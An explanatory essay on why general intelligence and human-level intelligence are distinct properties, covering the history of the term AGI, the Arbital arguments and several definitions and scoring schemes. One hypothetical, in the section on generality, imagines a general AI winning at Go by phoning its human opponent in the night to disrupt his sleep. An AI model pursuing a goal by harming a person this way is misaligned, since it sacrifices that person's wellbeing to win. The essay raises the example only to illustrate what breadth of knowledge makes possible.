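# General intelligence and human-level intelligence: why they can differ, and what goes wrong when AI writing equates them

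## What "general" and "human-level" mean, and how the two phrases merged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across many domains, including ones its makers never built into it. Human-level AI is AI that performs about as well as people do. Textbooks, forecasters and AI companies often use the two phrases interchangeably. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, defines AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the term mainly for "human-level general capability".

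"General" and "human-level" describe different properties. Generality is the range of problems a system can handle, or learn to handle, regardless of its skill at each. Level is how well the system performs, usually compared with people. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, relays the example of a pocket calculator, which calculates far better than any person but has no general intelligence. A mind could also, at least in principle, handle a wide range of problems with only modest skill.

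### Generality

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and act in many domains without built-in skills for them. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, but they can learn to do both, and an engineer can use a honeycomb structure to stiffen a dam. People have also worked out relativity and landed probes on Mars, though evolution prepared them for neither. Chimpanzees are clever and have brains about a third the size of ours, but they show nothing like this range. The definition leaves open how the human capacity works. Larger brains may account for part of the difference, and so may a few new mental procedures or improvements to old ones.

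General intelligence has limits. People learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, though walking is arguably the harder computation. Some problems are beyond any general intelligence. For example, no physically possible intelligence could recover a long random string from the scrambled fingerprint that a secure hash function makes of it, yet a trivial program with the answer stored inside it can output the string at once. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and humans just have much more of it than chimpanzees do.

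Researchers have not agreed on how wide a range of problems a "general" system must handle. Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026) distinguishes four readings. In the first, an AGI can solve all problems; critics like to attack this reading, but no AGI researcher has proposed it. In the second, it can solve all the problems humans can solve. In the third, it can solve all computable problems, a standard that mathematicians can state exactly but no real machine can meet. In the fourth, it can at least try any problem it is able to represent. The second reading is widely accepted, and it is the only one that defines AGI by reference to humans.

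AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, had almost no generality in any of these senses. Suppose its only aim was to reach a winning position on a physical board. Many things outside the game could affect that, including how well Lee slept, so waking him with a phone call at three in the morning might have helped more than a clever opening. AlphaGo could never have found this strategy because it searched only among legal Go moves, and more training at Go would have taught it nothing about telephones or tiredness.

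An AI with general intelligence could work out in steps that it should wake its opponent with phone calls. It would learn first that a person sits on the other side of the board, then that people play worse when tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. The plan needs all of these facts, which come from different domains. A system that understood phones but knew nothing about sleep would have no reason to call anyone. Finding the plan takes little skill at Go, so a mediocre player with this breadth could find it even though the strongest Go program in the world could not.

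### Level

A level of ability is first of all a level in one domain. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has an entry called *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. The entry defines a scale of relative ability and illustrates most of it with chess. The scale compares an AI with its own programmers and operators because the entry is about the point at which they can no longer predict what the AI will do, or beat it.

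| Rung | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing its operators cannot do | Chess programs in 1966, against a human master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
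| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or winning in ways that people do not understand | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers programs in 2007 |

The dates are rough, and Arbital gives no references for them. The 2016 entry is based on the author's impression that teams of a human and a chess program had begun to lose to programs playing alone, and the author asks readers for a citation.

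The human standard of comparison also changes partway up the scale, from a master in 1966 and 1986 to a strong amateur in 1991. The home computer that matched the amateur would presumably still have counted as infrahuman against the master, so "par-human at chess" means little unless the writer says which human players are meant.

The rungs also don't always come in this order. Anyone can learn perfect tic-tac-toe with a little practice, so an optimal program for that game is no better than a practiced person. In a richer game, a program might easily beat every master and still occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong. That program would be strongly superhuman but not efficient.

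Between 1966 and 2016 chess programs climbed nearly the whole ladder. At the end of it they could still do nothing except play chess.

### Human-level overall

To call a system human-level overall, someone needs a performance scale for each domain and must also decide which domains count, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine many results into one verdict. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed answer to any of these questions, or to how much time and computing power the system may use. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That conclusion is harsher than necessary, because writers can state their choices. Few do, even though different choices can reverse the verdict.

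*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then recording what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms in each faculty.

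A system that outperforms 99 percent of the sample in nine faculties and 10 percent in the tenth has an average of (9 × 99 + 10) / 10, or about 90 percent, which seems well above human level. But the same system fails if the rule requires the median or better in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues report the ten results separately in a profile, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

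Other researchers want a single number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a scheme, also with ten domains, that adapts psychologists' test batteries to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and the later GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A system could score 57 percent by being middling everywhere or by being excellent at most things and hopeless at the rest. The detailed results were very uneven, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory.

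Arbital discourages the phrase "human-equivalent" for a similar reason. The phrase suggests an AI that is roughly as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, and we have little reason to expect that balance from a machine.

### The g factor

Psychologists have their own rule for combining scores, and part of AGI's name comes from it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Marks in French and English, for instance, correlated at 0.67, which means they had about 45 percent of their variation in common (the square of the correlation). Spearman found that a single underlying score, inferred from all the results, correlated with French marks more strongly than English marks did, at 0.88. That score is g, for general intelligence, and IQ tests are meant to measure it.

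The simplest version of the model makes plain what g can and cannot describe. Write person $i$'s score on test $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m_j + a_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the average score on the test, $g_i$ is the person's g, $a_j$ is how strongly the test depends on g, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. Correlations between tests depend only on how people differ from the average, so $m_j$ drops out of the calculation. But $m_j$ is exactly where a capacity common to all people would show up. If every human being learned languages equally well, the ability to learn a language would leave no trace in g, although it is one of the plainest differences between people and chimpanzees.

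A statistic that predicts which pigeons fly best would likewise do little to explain how birds stay in the air. The existence of g is perhaps weak evidence that people have some widely applicable capacity, since skills with nothing in common would have less reason to correlate, but g does not measure how widely that capacity applies.

AI researchers adopted the word "general" but not the statistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that these researchers have argued about general intelligence in machines mostly without referring to the psychology literature, which already defined the phrase.

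### How the phrases merged

The founders of AI research in the 1950s took human thought as their target. Wang dates the retreat from that goal to the 1970s and 1980s, when most of the field turned to special-purpose programs, which people now call narrow AI.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in a paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud's definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" has three parts. The AI must at least match the human brain in speed and complexity, it must be able to reason with general knowledge, and it must be able to take the place of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. This definition already combines range of ability with level of ability. The word "advanced" leaves it unclear whether a less capable system could also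 be an AGI, and Burnell and colleagues omit the word when they quote the passage. Gubrud also doubted that AI would ever stop at human level, and expected it to take unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

That paper seems to have had no influence on what followed. A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for ideas around 2002 and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of the earlier use.

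Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he dropped the working title "Real AI" as too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", had other drawbacks. Its opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for IBM's Deep Blue, which was a very strong chess player. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" avoided both problems, marked the contrast with narrow AI, and had a pleasing echo of the g factor.

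These are all reasons to choose a word that describes range. The definition in the finished book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, doesn't require human-level ability either. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied, complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. Yet Goertzel describes the book's subject as AI with "broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". The same short account mentions his earlier formal definitions, which separate the generality of an intelligence from its degree. So the person who did most to spread the term knew the distinction well, but still described the project by its human-level goal.

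Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the new community deliberately did not build on earlier discussions of "human-level AI". He objected that those discussions tended to tie the problem to one particular method, but he did not object to people as the target. The two groups soon met. A workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009 aimed to produce a roadmap for AGI and took some of its ideas from two earlier workshops on measuring "Human Level AI". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) came out of that workshop, with Goertzel among its twelve authors. Its abstract begins with a roadmap toward "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)", which makes human level part of what "AGI" means in the rest of the paper.

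The article still focuses mainly on the contrast with narrow AI. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* but fumbled a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. Adams and colleagues compare adapting Watson to a new field to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Both machines had outplayed human champions, so these criticisms are about range. But Adams and colleagues state their goal as the range of general intelligence found in humans, and they borrow a test from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson based on the jobs people do for pay.

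Not everyone adopted the shortening. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, still writes "human-level AGI", which would be redundant if AGI already meant human-level. The roadmap records the shortening unusually clearly, but there is no sign that it caused the wider merger. By the 2020s the confusion had spread to other terms. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds writers conflating AGI with "strong AI" and "superintelligence" as well as with human-level AI.

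*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) suggests that people equate human intelligence with generality partly out of self-flattery. Self-flattery isn't needed to explain it, because humans were for a long time the only known example of general intelligence, so one phrase could serve for both ideas without causing trouble. The definition in *Learning to Play* shows how easily the two ideas merge. Its phrase "any intellectual task that a human can" perform uses humans both to supply the list of tasks and to set the pass mark. A machine that could attempt every task on the list, but did each one half as well as a person, would have a human's range and still fail the definition.

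## The case for keeping generality and human level apart

A machine with a person's range and half a person's skill is easy to describe, and *General intelligence*, an entry from the reference work Arbital, argues briefly that one could exist. Arbital is also the source of the ladder of chess programs. The entry survives on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion site LessWrong.

The entry has no byline, and its header lists only a February 2025 edit by a user called Morpheus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, very probably wrote it, because LessWrong credits him with a much shorter entry, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that has nearly the same wording in places. That shorter entry was last updated on 18 February 2017. The longer one was most likely written in 2016 or 2017, since its passage about phoning Lee Sedol at night would make little sense before the 2016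 match. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates Arbital's alignment writing to about 2015 to 2017, and the project ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

### The argument step by step

1. Humans have a far more widely applicable intelligence than any other animal, and we know of no second species that has it.
2. Evolution built humans in small steps from earlier primates and was not aiming at general intelligence. A typical human therefore also has special equipment for walking, running, throwing stones and outwitting other people, on top of whatever general intelligence strictly requires.
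3. Nothing we know shows that general intelligence requires all of this special equipment.
4. A mind that lacked some of the equipment would be weaker than a human mind.
5. So, for all we know, a mind could be weaker than ours and still be highly general.

The fourth step is implicit in the original entry. The entry also suggests that such a mind need not resemble a disabled human. A disability removes or changes part of a brain that otherwise developed on the human plan, whereas a machine could have a different plan from the start. Unlike any living creature, it might be very bad at reading faces and worse than us at most other things, yet still able to learn organic chemistry.

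The second premise also applies in the other direction. Human programmers have to represent code with a visual cortex and an auditory cortex that evolved for life on the savanna, which the entry gives as one reason people are such bad programmers. An AI with algorithms made for programming might easily write bug-free code. If so, human level in any field depends partly on what our ancestors happened to need, and there is no particular reason for a different mind to end up at the same level.

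### How much the argument proves

The conclusion is limited by its opening words, "for all we know". According to premise 3, nobody has found a necessary link between generality and the special equipment. That would be good evidence against a link if researchers had examined many general minds, but they had only one to examine. The argument therefore refutes the view that general intelligence and human level are the same by definition, or obviously inseparable, but it doesn't show that a weak general mind is likely.

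It is also vague about how weak the mind would be. A mind that lacked only the equipment for throwing stones would throw badly but match people at everything else, and few would call it below human level overall. To get a mind that is clearly weaker than ours, we have to remove equipment that helps with many tasks. But the more tasks a piece of equipment helps with, the more plausible it is that generality depends on it.

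With two more premises, the argument would show that general intelligence below human level is likely, not just possible. The first is that general intelligence still works, though less well, in a mind that lacks much of the equipment humans have. The second is that AI developers will build such minds, and that the weak stage will last long enough for someone to notice it.

There is some evidence that a mind can lack a major human ability and still be general. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do math, play chess and compose music. Most of these people presumably learned math and chess while they still had language, though, so their cases show that an adult mind can work without language, but not that a mind could become general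 without it.

*Evolution of Domain-Generality* argues that general mechanisms work mostly by manipulating information that specialized modules supply. Without those modules, a mind would have nothing to think about. This is a serious objection to a general intelligence with no specialized modules at all, but a much weaker one to a machine whose modules differ from ours, which might take in text or radar signals where we rely on sight.

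The second premise is easier to believe for some abilities than for others. Developers don't have to give an AI the ability to throw stones, and most won't. But an AI that learns from human writing may acquire some skill at outwitting people, whether or not its developers want it to.

### Does a single example suggest a link?

A critic can use the first premise to argue that generality and human-level performance may be inseparable. The only highly general minds we know perform at human level, and no known animal has the same generality at a lower level.

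The first half of this objection, that the only general species we know is at human level, has no force. It is true by definition, because "human level" means the level of humans. If octopuses had developed general intelligence first, the only general species they knew would have been at octopus level, whatever that level was.

The absence of weaker general species is better evidence. We would expect it if generality needs some minimum of mental power to work at all, but also if the intermediate species died out or the first general species spread across the planet before a second could evolve. Arbital acknowledges the apparently large gap between chimpanzees and humans, and replies that AI could develop along a different path. That reply is fair, but it again shows only that a different path is possible.

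The entry on general intelligence also proposes that problems which look very different often share hidden subproblems, which seems to favor a link. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between steering a ship, working at a forge, and fighting with a spear or a sword, but all four seem to involve correcting movements in real time, which neuroscientists associate with the cerebellum. A species with a better cerebellum would be better at all four. The entry presents the example as a deliberate oversimplification, but shared subproblems would explain why the one species that can land probes on Mars is also the one that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

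If that is right, levels in different domains tend to rise and fall together, but they don't have to be at the human level. Shared components also allow a second way to build a weak general mind, which is to keep every component and make each one worse. The resulting mind would be mediocre at steering ships, forging metal and fighting, but it could still learn all of them. This version also avoids the problem of the missing stone-throwing equipment, because it is weak at everything.

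### How weak can a general mind get?

There is probably a limit to what a person can learn, because general intelligence is a capacity to learn and learning takes time. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long an average person would need to learn a task, and counting the task as unlearnable if even a 120-year life would be too short.

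Under the same limit, a mind that learns exactly as people do but ten times more slowly could not learn any skill that takes a person more than 12 years. If it learned a hundred times more slowly, it could not learn any skill that takes a person more than about 14 months, which would include most professions. In this example, slower learning is a lower level of ability, and it shrinks the range of things the mind can do. The effect is milder for a machine that can run for centuries or move to faster hardware, but generality and level are not perfectly separable as long as learning time is limited.

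The distinction between generality and human level is clearer if we ignore speed. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, which a computing system has if it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system either has this property or lacks it, and Ruthenis believes the same is true of general intelligence. On this view, people can in principle model anything, using pen and paper to make up for a small working memory, and any other general mind would have to be general in exactly the sense that we are.

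General minds can still differ in level under this view, even though it rules out lesser degrees of generality and so seems to undermine the Arbital argument. Turing-complete machines have the same range but differ in speed. A hand-cranked one with enough paper tape can run any program that a data center can, only far more slowly. Ruthenis likewise expects general minds to vary in how much computing power they devote to general reasoning, how often they use it, and how easily instinct overrides it. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

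Ruthenis accepts that a weak general AI could exist, but disputes whether it would matter. Specialized tricks would still account for nearly all of its performance, so experimenters could easily miss the general part. Ruthenis also worries that developers might give the first general AI far more computing power than generality needs. It could then go from weak to strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. Anyone who expects a long period of weak general AI has to reject at least part of this account, and the Arbital argument provides no reason to do so.

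### Four combinations

If generality and level are separate properties, a system can be high on one and low on the other. Musser describes level as "a second dimension, independent of generality", and contrasts the pocket calculator with the first large language models, which were general though "barely articulate".

The description is Musser's own, but it introduces the views of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who argues that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. LLMs train on one task, predicting the next word, but doing that well requires grammar and much knowledge about the world. The trained model can then respond to an open-ended set of requests. Agüera y Arcas also thinks that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness.

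| | Low level at what it does | High level at what it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Low generality** | Chess programs in 1966, against a master | A pocket calculator; Deep Blue; AlphaGo |
| **High generality** | Disputed: the first LLMs; Arbital's hypothetical weak general mind | Human adults |

Three of the four combinations are uncontested, at least if "high generality" means about as much as humans have. Weak narrow programs have existed since the early days of AI, strong ones are common, and humans are general at human level by definition. These three show that a high level in some domain doesn't require generality. Whether generality requires a high level depends on whether anything belongs in the lower left cell, which combines high generality with a low level. Researchers still disagree about whether the first LLMs do.

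Young children also show that a mind can be general before it performs well. A three-year-old does worse than an adult at almost everything, yet has an enormous capacity to learn. But this weakness is a stage on the way to adult ability, so it doesn't tell us whether a mind could be general and stay weak permanently.

In the table, level means performance on only the tasks a system can do. The table would look different if level meant average performance over all tasks. Suppose a person scores 1 on each of 100 tasks. A narrow system that scores 2 on five of them and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, while a broad but weak system that scores 0.5 on all of them averages 0.5. The broad system has the higher average, even though it scores below the person on every task and the narrow system scores above the person on five. Under this second definition, breadth helps determine level, so the two can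 no longer vary independently.

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, makes the same point with a story about two drivers. Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on those three trips. Beth does better on every other trip, and can also avoid rush-hour traffic or plan the streets of another town. Who is the better driver depends on which trips we count.

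Musser's word "independent" also needs some care, because generality and level could be distinct dimensions and still be strongly correlated among the minds that anyone actually builds. Height and weight, for example, are different properties, but tall people usually weigh more. The calculator and the first LLMs can at most show that the dimensions are distinct, since two hand-picked examples give no evidence about the correlation.

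### Earlier versions of the distinction

Voss made part of the case for keeping generality and human level apart when the term "AGI" was new. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), which went online in August 2002 and became a chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, places generality on a continuum that runs from genetically fixed responses, through the flexible learning of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. Voss applied the idea of general intelligence to animal-like ability as well as to people, and planned a prototype that would start at roughly animal level and add language, abstract thought and formal logic later.

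Voss's essay ranks systems by the complexity they can cope with, and separately by how well they adapt to new requirements. This separates generality from level better than the continuum does, since a dog is both narrower and weaker than a person. Autonomous flight control systems rank alongside humans at the high end for complexity, but one built only for that job would rank near the bottom for adaptability. Voss also insists that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however few the system has so far, and by that standard a newly built AGI could know almost nothing.

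Voss expected greater generality to make a system worse in a given domain, all other things being equal. On this view, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM's engineers had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses. But Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement recounts that a variant of the AlphaGo algorithm later broke records in chess, and that the same algorithm also excelled at Atari video games. It was both more general than Deep Blue and better at chess. The later programs had better algorithms and hardware, so Voss may still be right about two systems with the same resources. Still, a more general system can evidently be either worse or better in a given domain than a narrower one.

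Goertzel made a related point when he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He was explaining that the early AGI researchers expected machines to go beyond us because they saw no reason to think humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. His remark is about what lies above human level and doesn't directly address weaker general minds. His 2014 survey comes closer to that subject. It concluded that tests for human-level AGI may be relatively simple to find, and gave the examples of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and a robot that can graduate from school or university. Measures of partial progress were more controversial. This may help explain why the field made an arbitrary point its main landmark, because people knew how to test for human level and had no agreed test for anything short of it.

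### Separating the terms from the other side

Yampolskiy also rejects equating AGI with human-level AI, but for the opposite reason. He argues that humans are not general enough. His paper begins with an imaginary company unveiling an AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level, and that most people can't do those things either.

The main argument uses a strict definition: an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail this test. Narrow AI systems can already estimate a person's appearance from a voice recording and work out passwords from the sound of typing, and Yampolskiy believes no unaided human could learn to do either. It follows that humans lack general intelligence and that a true AGI would be far above human level. The Arbital entry mentions a similar view, that some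 minds deserve to be called general intelligences but human brains do not, though it adds that nobody had yet been seen to hold it.

Under this definition, a mind can't be both general and weak. Yampolskiy treats AGI and superintelligence as equal in ability, so the definition sets AGI at a level far above the human one. The conclusion follows, but the definition leaves no word for the large difference in learning ability between humans and chimpanzees, which is what "general intelligence" meant in the Arbital argument. The Arbital entry warns against a similar mistake, noting that the limits of human generality don't make our lead over chimpanzees any less remarkable.

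## The case for defining AGI by human performance

Most definitions of AGI set the bar at human performance, some explicitly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may come after human-level AI, uses "AGI" without a qualifier as shorthand for "median human-level AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" more than twenty years earlier, co-wrote the report.

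This definition is a stipulation, a choice about what the term will mean. A term can require two different properties at once. A heavyweight boxer, for example, must be heavy and must box, but weight and boxing are different things. Range and level can likewise be separate properties even if a system needs both to count as AGI. A critic can fairly ask whether the combination deserves a name, and there is a good case that it does.

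### Why people make a good yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Anyone who defines generality in the abstract has to choose which problems count, and that choice can easily reflect their own tastes. Psychologists have spent more than a century mapping what people can do, so a list of human abilities at least describes a general mind that exists. This is a good reason to base the tasks on human abilities, though a weaker one for setting the passing score at human level.

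A better reason for a human pass mark is that general intelligence is hard to test directly. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes general intelligence without mentioning people, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly the ability to reach goals in many different areas without wasting resources. MIRI then concedes that this idea is hard to turn into a test. To pass any of the four tests it goes on to consider, a machine must do something people do: pass as human in a 30-minute conversation, make coffee in an unfamiliar house, earn a university degree, or do economically important jobs. Adams and colleagues chose a human goal for a similar reason. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, and a high-level goal was the best they could agree on.

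Without a stated test, it is hard to know what would count against a claim of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

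Comparisons with people can be much more definite. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human results allowed ARC Prize to report that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That claim can be checked, but it covers only one kind of task, and ARC Prize warns against treating success on the benchmark as proof of AGI.

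Human tests can still mislead when the test taker is a machine. In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis observes that psychologists and educators developed these tests to tell people apart, or to judge whether a person is fit for something. The tests take for granted much that all people share. Chess is the best-known example of the problem. As MIRI recounts, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. They also allowed that a machine might succeed through a trick as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg. Deep Blue more or less did, and it could do nothing except play chess. A test based on human performance therefore has to cover many tasks before it provides any evidence of generality.

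The strongest argument for defining AGI by human performance is that reaching the human level has economic consequences. Goertzel called that level "an arbitrary point", which is true in a theory of possible minds but not in an economy, where the alternative to a machine is usually a person. An employer choosing between the two wants to know which does the job better and what each costs. If machines can do nearly everything people are paid to do, most people may lose their bargaining power, regardless of how the machines work internally. Brynjolfsson (2022) calls one such outcome the "Turing Trap", in which wealth and power become concentrated and people without power have no way to improve their situation.

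Several definitions refer to the human work that AI could do. Nils Nilsson argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean most paid work could be automated. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also treats the ability to automate most cognitive labor as a milestone, but warns that adoption may lag well behind ability.

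The argument has a limit, because some large consequences don't depend on a human range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Human-level AGI is a sensible milestone for questions about work, but a much narrower system may matter more for questions about weapons.

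### What the main definitions require

Four influential definitions all refer to people, but they don't set the same bar.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Level | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Jobs people do for pay, including manual work | Acceptable performance | People who ordinarily do those jobs |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | "Humans", with no further detail |
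| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten cognitive abilities, without physical skills | Equal or better | A well-educated adult |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal | The median person today |

Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of job titles, which includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. To colleagues who might find the test far too difficult, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He later relaxed the test so that it would be enough to show that we *could* automate the jobs, whether or not anyone did, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

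The employment test doesn't require generality, because a thousand special-purpose programs, one for each job, would together pass it. Nilsson saw this and didn't want it. In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argues for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with minimal though extensive built-in abilities and could learn any of thousands of jobs. He valued generality as the way to reach the goal, but the fraction of jobs done measures only the result.

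OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's test because it requires a machine to outperform human workers, not just equal them. It also requires autonomy. But the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most working hours, or most of what employers pay in wages. A machine might outperform everyone in a few very common jobs that make up a large share of working hours but a small share of occupations. Nilsson's fraction has the same problem if geographer and retail salesperson each count as one job.

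OpenAI has not always described AGI in the same way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without listing tasks or specifying which humans. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new statement of principles from chief executive Sam Altman gives AGI less prominence than the charter did.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a criterion for AGI. They note reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Their own definition requires an AI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility" and "proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and the level of each.

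### A score out of 100

To make this definition testable, Hendrycks and colleagues devised the ten-part scheme on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from test results, but leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, for example, two points are for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning, and one for working out a hidden rule from feedback. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding others, half marks for induction and none for the hidden rule, for a total of seven points.

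| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a closed can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
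| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
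| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system can lose points because its range of abilities is too narrow or because its level of performance is too low. GPT-4 scored zero for visual processing because the researchers judged that it could not perceive or generate images at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each lost four points under memory retrieval because they could retrieve information but stated falsehoods too often. The total score combines both kinds of failure. It also gives no credit for performance above the human level, so GPT-5's ten for mathematics would still be ten if the model were far better at it than any well-educated adult.

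Much stronger models have appeared since these scores were published, so 57 percent is no guide to the best current AI. In August 2026 the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still used the original table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, he added that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast.

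Critics have focused on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using a simple average. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

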